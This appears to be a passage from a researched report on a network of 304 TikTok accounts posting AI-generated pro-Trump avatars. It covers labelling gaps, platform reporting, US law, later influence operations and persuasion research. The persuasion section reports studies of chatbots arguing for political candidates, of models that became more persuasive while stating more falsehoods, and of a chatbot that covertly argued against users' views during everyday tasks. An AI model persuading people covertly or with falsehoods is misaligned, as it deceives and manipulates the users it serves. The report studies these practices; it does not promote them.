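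The platforms' rules differ most on advertising. Meta and YouTube sell political ads in the United States, while TikTok bans them even when they name their sponsor. The ban covers paying a creator to make a political post. A consultant who paid for a hundred pro-Trump avatars would therefore break TikTok's rules even if every video carried an AI label.

Since 2024, Meta has required advertisers to disclose when a political ad uses AI to show a realistic-looking person who does not exist. That closely resembles these avatars, but Hsu described ordinary posts, and operators who don't buy ads don't go through the advertiser checks. Meta would have to notice the avatars in the same way as any other unlabelled video.

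Platforms can also discourage spam by limiting which videos earn money. Search Engine Journal notes that YouTube updated its payment rules in July 2025 to deal with repetitive and inauthentic videos, and that Meta soon introduced measures against unoriginal content. These rules can make avatar videos less profitable for people who depend on platform payments, but they have little effect on people who sell face cream or subscriptions elsewhere.

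### Why the labels failed

The labelling system relies first on creators to label their own content, and an operator who wants viewers to think that Katie is a real woman from Iowa has a reason not to.

TikTok can also add a label itself. This is easiest when the video carries Content Credentials, a record attached to the file that shows how it was made. TikTok can read this record and label the video automatically. This fails if the AI tool doesn't add the record, or if the record is lost before the video reaches TikTok. Playing the clip on a screen and recording it again removes the record and takes no technical skill.

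TikTok's invisible watermark is harder to remove, but it has a similar gap. Particle.news' *TikTok to Test Invisible Watermarks and Let Users Tune AI Content* reports that TikTok planned to add it to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that already had Content Credentials. A clip made with an outside tool and uploaded without Content Credentials would get no watermark either.

That leaves classifiers, which estimate from the pictures and sound whether a video is AI-generated. They have to be extremely accurate, because most videos of people talking to a camera are real. Suppose that users upload a million such videos, of which 10,000 are AI-generated. A classifier that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real videos will label 9,000 videos correctly and 9,900 wrongly. TikTok could require more certainty before adding a label, but it would then miss more of the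 fakes. The error rates of TikTok's classifiers are not public.

By July 2026, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to ChannelX. That total reflects the scale of the labelling system but doesn't measure how many videos it misses. AI Forensics found in 2025 that TikTok had labelled only 2.4% of the posts whose creators hadn't disclosed their use of AI.

Still, TikTok could have noticed the accounts without recognising that the woman was AI-generated. According to the California filing, TikTok's automated systems also examine descriptions, sounds and how people operate their accounts. A computer could easily have matched the 13 identical biographies. But TikTok describes its similarity detection mainly as a way to find more copies of something that already breaks the rules or needs review. It may have had nothing to compare the accounts with until it decided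 that one of them was a problem.

TikTok may also send videos with many views to human moderators. A moderator who received one of the avatar videos with 500,000 views would have seen a woman praising the president, which TikTok allows. Unless the moderator noticed a warped flag or looked at other accounts, they would have had little reason to remove the video.

Other kinds of fakery are easier to block. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that works with the alliance, tested how well platforms resisted fake comments on advertisements. TikTok stopped all of them, while Instagram had 340% of the expected number after 72 hours. Such defences would not catch comments that real people leave on an AI avatar's posts, because only the avatar is fake.

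### Why spam may not appear in reports on influence operations

TikTok publishes information about the covert influence operations it removes, but counts spam separately. Its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the third quarter of 2022 already listed the two under different headings. Once TikTok had classified the 304 accounts as spam, they did not belong on its 2026 list of influence operations. Their absence from the list would follow from that classification, so it would not be independent support for the company's finding.

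A match would also be difficult to recognise. According to Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, TikTok's reports give the countries involved, the number of accounts, their followers and the operators' methods. One entry describes six accounts from Kazakhstan with almost 493,000 followers, whose operators took pages that were already popular and used them to criticise American foreign policy. If TikTok listed, say, 40 accounts posing as Americans, outsiders would need the account names to tell whether these were one of Hsu's clusters.

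In its report for the last quarter of 2023, TikTok said it lists a network only after it has finished investigating, removing and reviewing it. An operation that TikTok discovered in April could therefore appear in a much later report.

Google's reports have a similar focus. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) includes 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that attacked one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. Google doesn't always name a country of origin. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) has an entry on 40 channels that supported the Bangladeshi government, but it doesn't specify where they were run from. The bulletins can therefore include networks whose operators are unknown, but there is no reason for them to include channels that YouTube terminates as ordinary spam.

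Meta's main threat report for the first half of 2026 came out on 11 March, five weeks before Hsu's article, so it can't show how Meta responded. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) names Russia, Iran and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations.

TikTok publishes more on this subject than its competitors do, according to NATO StratCom COE. But Antipov points out that TikTok's reports don't make clear how many people saw a network's posts before they were removed, or how long the network went unnoticed. Those figures would also be useful for the 304 accounts, however TikTok classifies them.

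### How US law applied

Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (October 2026) that the use of AI in politics was not regulated at the federal level. Ordinary election law still applies to AI-generated material, but its disclaimer rules concern who paid for a message, not whether the speaker exists.

The main provisions are section 30120 of title 52 of the US Code and section 110.11 of the Federal Election Commission's regulations. Political committees must identify themselves in their public communications. Other people generally must do so only if they call for the election or defeat of a particular federal candidate or ask for political donations. On the internet, a "public communication" means something a person pays to place on someone else's website, app or advertising platform.

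An unpaid TikTok post by an anonymous account therefore normally falls outside these rules. The racetrack video would probably not need a disclaimer even if an individual had paid to run it as an ad, because it mentions only Trump, who was not on the ballot, and doesn't ask for votes or money. It is less clear whether the rules apply when a campaign pays a firm to run avatar accounts but pays TikTok nothing, because lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as paying for placement.

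Federal law also bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. If the man behind Katie lives abroad, prosecutors would have to show that he was spending money to influence an election and not just trying to sell his face cream.

California's law on undisclosed bots sounds more relevant. Sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code, in force since 2019, prohibit using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also intends to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

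However, the law defines a bot as an automated account on which a person is responsible for practically none of the posts or actions. An AI-generated face doesn't make an account automated. If the man behind Katie writes her scripts, generates the videos and uploads them himself, her account is probably not a bot under this law. If software does all of this and also answers comments, the account probably is a bot.

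California would then have to prove his purpose. Deceptive posts selling hair-removal cream fit the law's commercial provision better than general praise of Trump fits its provision on votes. The state would also have to find him, and the law does not require TikTok to do so.

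## Operators traced in later cases, August to November 2026

Between August and November 2026, investigators exposed several other campaigns in which many accounts posted very similar political messages, and in some cases they identified an operator. None is known to involve the people behind the 304 accounts, but they show what kinds of operator exist and what it took to find them.

### A network that stole real people's faces

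The operator of the campaign that most resembles the 304 accounts is still unknown. On 12 November the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group based at McGill University in Montreal, published a report on 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts. Steel and colleagues found them by tracing the same video format, titles, captions and typing errors from one account to another. Hsu had used similar evidence to link many of the 304.

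The accounts posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November, which drew 22.1 million plays. Activity grew from three accounts posting two videos a day between them to 157 active accounts posting 108 a day. Most of the videos (84%) were about Canada, and its trade war with the United States accounted for 71% of the views. The period also included votes in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, as well as the American midterms. The most-played story, a fabrication about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, had 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total.

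Many of these videos show real people, unlike the avatars in Hsu's article. In June, for example, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which she seemed to discuss tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Whoever made it had taken the first 21 seconds of her video, looped them forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, added an AI voice and redrawn her lips to match. The researchers compared the pixels in the two versions on a scale where 1 means identical. The hair scored 0.90 and the eyes 0.84, but the mouth only 0.61.

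That is much firmer proof of manipulation than a warped flag, but it requires an original video for comparison, and none exists for the blonde at the racetrack. Real people also have followers who may notice a fake. Cole Bennett, who comments on Albertan politics, learned from his followers in October that videos were using his face with an AI voice, as Serapio (2026) reported in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*.

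TikTok's AI label appeared on 4% of the videos that used real creators' footage, and none of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI. AI Forensics had found a similarly low rate in 2025, although the samples are very different. Altered footage may be especially hard for a classifier to detect because most of the picture came from a camera.

### How the clock pointed outside North America

Steel and colleagues concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. Much of their evidence was the timing of the accounts' activity. People who run accounts have to sleep, so a gap in activity that recurs at the same hours each day for months can suggest where they live. This network was least active during the night in East and Southeast Asia.

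Suppose posting falls sharply between 1 and 7 a.m. in Beijing. Toronto is 12 hours behind in summer, so the lull there runs from 1 to 7 p.m. An operator in Toronto would have to post little every afternoon and then post through the night.

Posting times can mislead, because software can publish a video at any hour, so an operator in Asia could appear to be in Canada, or the reverse. Registration times are a useful second check, since scheduling a post doesn't change when someone opened the account. In this network, neither fit North American time zones. Someone could have faked both, but that would have taken a lot of effort, and the network's repeated typing errors suggest its operators weren't that careful.

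The time zone can't identify a country, because Manila, Singapore and Perth share it with Beijing. The researchers' only evidence for a country was that some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. Instagram listed Raven as based in China. Serapio summarised the likely location as "east or south Asia", but the summary by Steel and colleagues refers to East and Southeast Asia. That would not include India, where the creator of "Emily Hart" lived.

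The settings are a good reason to investigate China, but they are weak evidence of who controlled the accounts. A Chinese speaker may live in Malaysia, and an operator may have bought the accounts from someone else. In a separate 2026 investigation, Graphika traced fake Facebook accounts used by the Chinese influence campaign Spamouflage to a seller it judged with high confidence to be in Bangladesh. In that case, the accounts' origin would have been a misleading guide to the country of the people using them.

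A similar analysis of the 304 accounts might have shown whether their operators kept American hours. Hsu did not report one.

### Why its purpose stayed unknown

The network had no visible way to make money. By contrast, 340 Facebook pages that researchers at the same university had exposed in June made money from AI-generated fake news. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), those pages used one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

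TikTok's direct payments were not a realistic source of income for the 257 accounts either. The accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States. These 30,522 followers were more than half of the total, which must therefore have been below about 61,000. At most six accounts could have had the 10,000 followers that TikTok's rewards program requires, and probably fewer did. Small followings would also have made the accounts less attractive to buyers.

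The scripts don't reveal a consistent aim. In late October, one Instagram account posted six videos based on the same clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one he appeared to announce that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. A government trying to divide Canadians might publish both messages, but so might a spammer testing which got more views.

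Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert, told Serapio that people could make such videos out of "pure boredom", without any agenda. This may be true of some deepfakes, but boredom is a poor explanation for 108 videos a day.

All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before the report came out. TikTok announced that it had taken down accounts linked to the network on 13 November, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). TikTok's removal of the 304 accounts had also become public only after outsiders investigated them.

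### "Ghost creators" and the company that hired them

Tani reported on 2 September that a group of YouTube channels attacking Democratic politicians had been traced to Caleb Chan, a recent economics and politics graduate, and his company Virelox. The presenters posed as independent commentators, but several were paid actors, and they read scripts that seemed to be at least partly written by AI. Chan called his performers "ghost creators". The channels had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments.

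As with the 304 accounts, the first clues were similarities. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, noticed that many of the channels used the same music and phrases. Seven accounts, for example, posted videos with the line "here's the part that should stop you cold." Riddance also analysed 622 transcripts and found that two of the channels shared 304 script segments (a number unrelated to the 304 accounts), according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. These similarities suggested a common source but didn't identify it.

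The name came from other evidence. Frank George, the actor who played "William", told Tani that he got the work through a broker called "Casgains", the name of Chan's finance channel and of one of his companies. Chan's companies had also advertised for people to present political news, and one advertisement offered $26 a video. A Google search turned up an internal Casgains dashboard that tracked several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem".

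Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026) reports that Chan confirmed the details on 3 September, which makes this attribution unusually secure. YouTube terminated 20 channels for breaking its spam policies. Clips from the videos survived on TikTok, where Riddance had found dozens of accounts recirculating them.

Chan's motive remained open to dispute after he was identified as the operator. Tani concluded that Chan wanted advertising revenue and had seen that attacks on Democrats were popular. Chan had told Tani that Virelox accepted no money from campaigns or other political clients. After publication, though, he described the videos as "detailed exposés of hypocritical socialists", which sounds more like a political motive. Both motives could be genuine, and the label "anti-Dem" could fit either, but Chan had an obvious reason to prefer being seen as a campaigner rather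 than a spammer.

Tani's explanation gets some support from an actor who changed sides. "Felmon" presented an anti-Trump channel that stopped posting in May, when fewer of its videos were doing well. A few weeks later, he appeared on a pro-Trump channel. But Chan denied any connection with the second channel, so Felmon's move is weaker evidence about Chan than about the market.

The dashboard also showed that the audience of one persona, "Victoria Foster", was 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55. Google's chatbot had recommended much the same audience to the creator of Emily Hart.

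Virelox is therefore a precedent for a company that makes one-sided political videos, apparently without a political client. It is a weaker precedent for the method, because its presenters were human and Chan said it didn't use AI avatars. Using real people also helped the channels avoid YouTube's automatic AI labels, which apply to AI-generated video but not to a real person reading an AI-written script.

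### Paid creators with progressive messages

Hsu had found no left-leaning network of AI avatars, but real people were being paid to deliver repetitive political messaging on the left too. In *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, published in The New York Times on 22 September, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid as much as $30 a post to make videos about affordability.

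One of the creators, "Drew", presented himself on TikTok as a young man near Dallas who was struggling with grocery bills. His video comparing the cost of living in Texas and California got nearly 3 million views. His LinkedIn profile identified him as Alex Forrester, from Utah, and he said he was now in Florida. In June he posted a video admitting that someone had paid for all of it and that he didn't live in Texas. He later deleted that video.

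Paige Dunmeyer appeared to move around even more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 30 August that she had posted dozens of videos promoting Tom Steyer in California's primary. Weeks later, on a different account, she complained about prices "here in Michigan" and supported Haley Stevens in the state's Senate race. On a third account she talked about affordability in Wisconsin. Corporate records showed that she lived in Kansas City, Missouri, and had registered with SideShift, a company that supplies creators for this kind of work.

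A human speaker's persona can therefore be as misleading as an AI avatar's, at least about where the speaker lives. The practice extended beyond progressives, since similar campaigns paid people to promote a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and to oppose a bill backed by the crypto industry.

This is a clear precedent for domestic groups paying for large numbers of similar political videos, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for the 304 accounts. The videos also cost more. At $30 each, 100 videos cost $3,000, while generating 100 avatar videos would have cost $100 to $300 at the prices Lakhani gave Hsu.

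Human performers also make a campaign easier to trace. Forrester had an online work history and confessed in public, and George answered a reporter's message. An operator who uses AI avatars needs fewer people, so fewer people might reveal who is paying. This may be one reason reporters could identify the buyers in these cases but not the people behind the pro-Trump avatars.

### Fake American voters and Spamouflage

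The evidence for a foreign precedent relies much more on the accounts' histories. Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*, published on 30 October, describes three sets of activity on X that Graphika linked to Spamouflage. Some of the accounts posed as American voters, and others amplified divisive posts.

In the first set, the account @speedysmm4547 named a removed account in its biography and told users to follow the new one instead. Graphika had previously linked the removed account to Spamouflage. In the second set, four accounts that had earlier posted typical Spamouflage material promoted "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. The campaign's usual targets include the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui and the spiritual group Falun Gong, which probably interest few ordinary American voters.

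The third set centred on the repurposed Philippine culture account. It lay dormant from 2022 to 2024, then posted both for and against Trump and supported the American Communist Party. Spamouflage accounts and other inauthentic pro-China accounts amplified it. Graphika couldn't tell how the account had changed hands, so the accounts promoting it are better evidence of who runs it now than its history is.

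All three sets also contained full-width punctuation, meaning commas and full stops that take up as much space as a Chinese character and look odd in English text. Chinese-language keyboards can produce these marks. They are a useful clue to the writer's keyboard, but many people outside China use the same kind. The missing space in "America,and" on the pro-Trump TikTok accounts is a different mistake and doesn't point to any particular country.

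Most of the engagement came from other accounts in the same networks. That makes coordination more likely, although a spammer buying fake engagement could produce the same pattern. Graphika's strongest evidence is the links to known Spamouflage accounts, though it called one of the accounts only "likely" linked.

The connection to the Chinese state comes from earlier investigations. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, Meta said it had connected different clusters of Spamouflage activity and attributed the operation to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Graphika's attribution therefore has two steps, linking the accounts on X to Spamouflage and Spamouflage to China.

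In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), Alethea used a similar approach to attribute, with high confidence, a campaign of more than 50 fake personas on X to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. The personas posed as Israelis and French voters, but the campaign also targeted the American midterms. More than 1,000 other accounts spread their posts using a technique that Alethea had first seen Doppelgänger use in 2024.

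Investigators can recognise such operations because the operators reuse old accounts and methods. A new foreign operation would leave much less to compare, so the lack of a published match for the 304 accounts is only modest evidence against foreign involvement. AI was also a small part of what Graphika found on X. It mentioned one account that had used an AI-generated video to criticise the democratic process, whereas the TikTok accounts used hundreds of talking pro-Trump avatars.

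Each of the four explanations for the 304 accounts now has at least one precedent, counting Emily Hart as the independent spammer. The table compares the evidence in the later cases with what Hsu and TikTok made public in April.

| Case | AI or people | Operator | Funding | Motive | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 304 accounts | AI avatars | Unknown | Unknown | Engagement, according to TikTok; researchers stressed persuasion | Shared captions, biographies and characters; TikTok's unpublished account data |
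| Stolen faces on TikTok and Instagram | Real people's footage with AI voices and lips | Unknown, almost certainly outside North America | Unknown; no visible income | Unknown | Shared formats and errors, posting and registration times, language settings |
| Ghost creators on YouTube | Human presenters, scripts at least partly by AI | Caleb Chan's company Virelox | Advertising revenue, according to Tani; Chan denied having political clients | Money, according to Tani; Chan later presented himself as ideological | An actor's statement, job advertisements, an internal dashboard and Chan's confirmation |
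| Paid creators of affordability videos | People | A progressive group | The group paid up to $30 a post | Political persuasion | For "Drew", a LinkedIn profile and a deleted confession |
| Fake American voters on X | Mostly ordinary posts, with at least one AI-generated video | Accounts linked to Spamouflage, which Meta tied to people associated with Chinese law enforcement | Unknown | Apparently to undermine trust in American democracy | Account histories, a successor account, punctuation and mutual amplification |

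## Whether the videos could change opinions or votes

For one of the videos to win the Republicans a vote, someone has to see it, probably believe that the person in it is real, and change their mind about politics or about what other people think. They then have to vote differently, or turn out when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The published evidence on the 304 accounts includes some figures for views and an impression of what commenters believed, but nothing on changes in opinions or votes.

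DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. Graphika, however, found in *Cheap Tricks* that AI had made campaigns such as Spamouflage and Doppelgänger faster and larger, while the content stayed poor. The 304 accounts may not have been a campaign, but the distinction between output and influence applies to them too. Hundreds of accounts posting avatars are evidence of how much their operators could produce, but not of whether the videos persuaded anyone.

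### How many people saw the videos

Hsu's figures of more than 35,000 followers and more than 500,000 views cover only the more successful accounts and posts. Neither Hsu nor TikTok appears to have published the total views for the 304 accounts or how many different people saw their videos. Readers can't work out the total either, because they don't know how many posts passed 500,000 views.

Even a total view count would not show how many people watched the videos. Someone who sees ten of them adds at least ten views, and replays may add more, depending on how TikTok counts them. Bots may also have added views. The human viewers would include minors and foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. Follower counts have similar problems, since one person can follow several of the accounts and some of the accounts followed each other.

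A view is also weak evidence of attention. In *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), Americans scrolling freely through a copy of the TikTok app watched on average 28% of a video by a pro-China influencer, compared with 20% of one from a popular entertainment account. An avatar may make its point sooner than that, because a viewer who leaves after three seconds can already have heard "If you support Trump".

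### Whether viewers thought the avatars were real

The researchers Hsu consulted may well be right that many users took the avatars for real people, but the comments can't show what share of viewers did, because commenters are not a representative sample.

Comments may not show what share of viewers believed an avatar was real. Suppose a video has 500,000 views and 5,000 comments, and 4,000 of the comments address the avatar as a real woman. That is 80% of the comments, but there is only one comment for every hundred views. A man who thinks she is real has a reason to compliment her, while someone who recognises the AI may scroll on. Other people comment because they have spotted a fake. And when an avatar asks Trump supporters to name their state, most of the answers will come from Trump supporters, who may be less inclined to doubt a woman who agrees with them.

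AI videos can fool people even on a platform made for them. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes comments on Sora, OpenAI's platform for AI-generated video, from users who had briefly forgotten that the videos were artificial. Other users doubted whether other commenters were real. This makes it believable that some TikTok users mistook unlabelled avatars for real people, but it doesn't help estimate how many.

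It is less clear how much the belief matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots that identified themselves as human with chatbots that identified themselves as AI. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.00 points on the study's scale immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later, neither distinguishable from zero. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages about policy. Almost 95% of the participants who saw an AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Older participants responded somewhat more negatively to messages with an AI label than to those with a human one.

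Both studies tested written arguments made by AI. The merits of an argument for a higher minimum wage, for example, don't depend on who wrote it. The avatars mostly didn't make arguments. One avatar, a Black woman in uniform, bets that Trump supporters from every state will comment, presenting herself as an example of a Trump supporter. A viewer who knows she doesn't exist has no reason to count her as one. Whether viewers believe an avatar is real should therefore matter more here than it did in the experiments, particularly for the effect that worried Andrew Yoon of CivAI.

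### The argument about a false majority

In The Star's version of the article, Yoon describes the volume of videos as "flooding the zone" to create "a false sense of a majority opinion." This can work only if viewers see many of the videos, believe the speakers are separate real people, and infer from them what the country thinks. It can change viewers' politics only if they also care what the majority thinks.

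Nobody has published how many of the videos a typical viewer saw. A count of 10,000 views could mean that 10,000 people saw one video each or that 100 people saw 100 each, and only in the second case would viewers have seen what looked like many Trump supporters. TikTok's recommendation system makes the second pattern somewhat more likely, because it shows people more of what they watch.

Researchers have measured how much of a conversation planted stories can take up on another platform, X. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, spread about Volodymyr Zelensky. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together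 before, so the researchers could count the posts that did and compare them with all the posts about Zelensky. On average, a planted story made up about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it appeared.

The avatars probably made up far less than 8% of what Americans saw about Trump on TikTok, because so many genuine videos are about him. The Russian campaign also used established influencers to pass its stories to real people, who repeated them. But Yoon's argument requires only that the avatars made up a large share of some people's feeds, not of the whole app.

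The changing faces help make the speakers look like separate people. Anyone who noticed the same farm woman on three accounts would presumably become suspicious, but people who see the videos one at a time on the For You page are unlikely to notice. The comments may be more convincing than the avatars. If hundreds of people answer an avatar's question by naming their states, many of them are probably real Trump supporters, and even a viewer who doesn't believe the avatar is real can see them all in one place.

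The weakest part of the argument is the inference that videos in TikTok feeds could change national opinion. TikTok chooses videos to suit each user, so pro-Trump avatars may mostly reach people who already like Trump. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research that found that few people chose to watch CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and that those who did already had a very positive view of China. The people it could have persuaded most were the least likely to watch. If the same is true of the avatars, most of their viewers could not have become much more favourable to Trump.

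That objection is stronger against the claim that the videos change opinions than against the claim that they create a false impression of a majority, because a Trump supporter can still come away with an exaggerated idea of how many people agree. The consequences are hard to predict, since that supporter might speak up more, but might also expect the Republicans to win comfortably and see no need to vote.

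Some evidence suggests that people follow artificially promoted opinions. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), participants chose an opinion and could keep or change it after seeing promoted opinions of unknown origin. When the researchers promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases. However, if two opinions are nearly level, only a few people have to switch for them to change places. Choosing between comments in an experiment is also a much smaller commitment than supporting a party.

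Linvill suggested that the videos could also have influence without changing voters' minds, because policymakers may mistake what people seem to be talking about for what the public believes. Trump's repost shows that at least one avatar's content reached him. It doesn't show that he thought the avatar was real or that it affected his view of public opinion, and he probably already believed he was popular.

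### What experiments on persuasion have found

No published experiment appears to have tested how these videos, or AI-generated supporters of a politician more generally, affect people's opinions. The closest experiments on short videos featured real people, and most research on AI persuasion has used text. The studies covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) generally measured participants' opinions before and after they read something or had a conversation with an AI.

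#### Short videos by real people

The experiment by Incerti and colleagues comes closest in format. About 8,600 Americans spent four minutes on the researchers' copy of TikTok. Each group's feed contained real videos by pro-China influencers, videos by Chinese state media, or only videos unrelated to politics. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, and the rest could skip any of them.

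Each additional minute of influencer videos raised participants' opinion of China by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, while each minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. Neither affected whether participants signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

A tenth of a point per minute is a large effect for such a short exposure, but there are several reasons not to apply that figure to the avatars' videos. Most Americans have thought much harder about Trump than about China's electric cars and modern cities, which featured in the most effective videos. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after viewing, so the effect may have faded within days. And someone would have to watch 20 of the three-second clips that Tynan described from some pro-Trump accounts to reach a minute.

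For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues ran a longer experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. To make sure people watched, they offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes on the creators' videos. Those participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in total.

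Their views on policy moved to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with people who followed non-political creators. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to the left of about 54% of it. Participants who followed mainly political creators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. There was no detectable effect on turnout.

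This is good evidence that social media videos can affect votes, even in a presidential election. But the creators were real people whom participants came to know over several months, and the effects were greatest among those who felt connected to them and trusted them. Viewers would find it harder to form that kind of relationship with an avatar whose hair and eyes keep changing, though Emily Hart's subscribers show that it is possible. The study also found larger effects on people who initially disagreed with the creators, so if the avatars mostly reached Trump's supporters, they missed the viewers who were easiest to persuade.

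#### AI-generated candidates

*Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) tested AI-generated videos of political candidates. Two experiments kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same while varying the visual style and how personally the candidate spoke to viewers. Neither an influencer's style nor a more personal script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. Yet in 16,572 real Instagram videos from candidates' accounts, informal visuals were associated with higher engagement. Seeming incompetent matters less for an avatar that isn't running for office, but the results are still a good reason not to treat likes and comments as a measure of persuasion.

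#### Conversations with chatbots

Hsu's article says that AI "can meaningfully shift voter opinion". The best-known evidence for this is two studies published in Nature and Science in December 2025. Both tested conversations with chatbots, not short videos.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 election for the American part of the Nature study. Each talked to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Harris. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, while the pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but substantially more than one would expect from a traditional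 video advertisement. Chatbots that agreed with a participant had a smaller effect. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they had agreed to listen.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study, with 76,977 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting the models to give more information, although more of it was then false. Chatbots can evidently be very persuasive, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) even tested them against champion debaters. But the line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" contains no information about policy, and a video can't respond to a viewer's objections.

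*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. In a vote on the payment, the corresponding changes would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller change could not be distinguished from zero.

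This was partly because 40% of the people in the first group never encountered the subject, whereas TikTok can show someone a political video without the subject coming up first. But even participants who did receive the chatbot's arguments moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations, and those who were likely to encounter them more often were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else persuades weakly, and an avatar seen while scrolling through unrelated videos is probably closer to that than to a debate. Velez and colleagues caution that effects as small as 0.034 could still matter in a close election.

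### Votes and the election result

Opinions and behaviour don't always change together. In the two video experiments, opinions changed but petition signing and turnout did not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but those effects came from conversations with AI rather than videos.

In a hypothetical example, one avatar video has 500,000 views from 250,000 people, of whom 200,000 are eligible American voters. Half of those voters believe the avatar is real, and one in a thousand of those believers votes Republican because of the video, which gains 100 votes. A hundred such videos with entirely different audiences would gain 10,000 votes, an average of about 23 per House district. That could decide only an extremely close race. The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand rate, which nobody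 has measured.

No study of the 304 accounts' effect on voters appears to have come out in the month after the election. The Democrats won, but a win by either party wouldn't show whether the videos changed votes, because that depends on how people would have voted without them. If a Republican lost a district by 1,000 votes but would have lost it by 1,050 without the videos, the videos helped the candidate without changing the outcome.

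Voters also saw much other political material. *Falsi giornali locali e slopaganda* (Capoccia, 2026), published the day after the election, described how groups on both sides had funded partisan websites posing as local newspapers, with names like "Ohio Pulse" and "Iowa Voice", and had used AI videos to attack their opponents. Even if someone could show that AI-generated material had changed votes, it would be hard to attribute any of those votes to the TikTok accounts.

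Timing makes a large effect less likely. TikTok was already removing the accounts in April, so unless others replaced them, any effect on opinion had to last more than six months to influence the November election. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, the changes in participants' views of the parties were stronger around election day than in January.

Comparing districts wouldn't show whether the videos changed votes, because TikTok would probably have shown the avatars most often where Trump was already popular. Districts with more views would then have more Republican votes even if the videos did nothing. A better study would compare people who had seen the videos with otherwise similar people who hadn't. For the 304 accounts, TikTok would have to provide the viewing records. Incerti and colleagues cite research that found no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour from exposure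 to the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 election.
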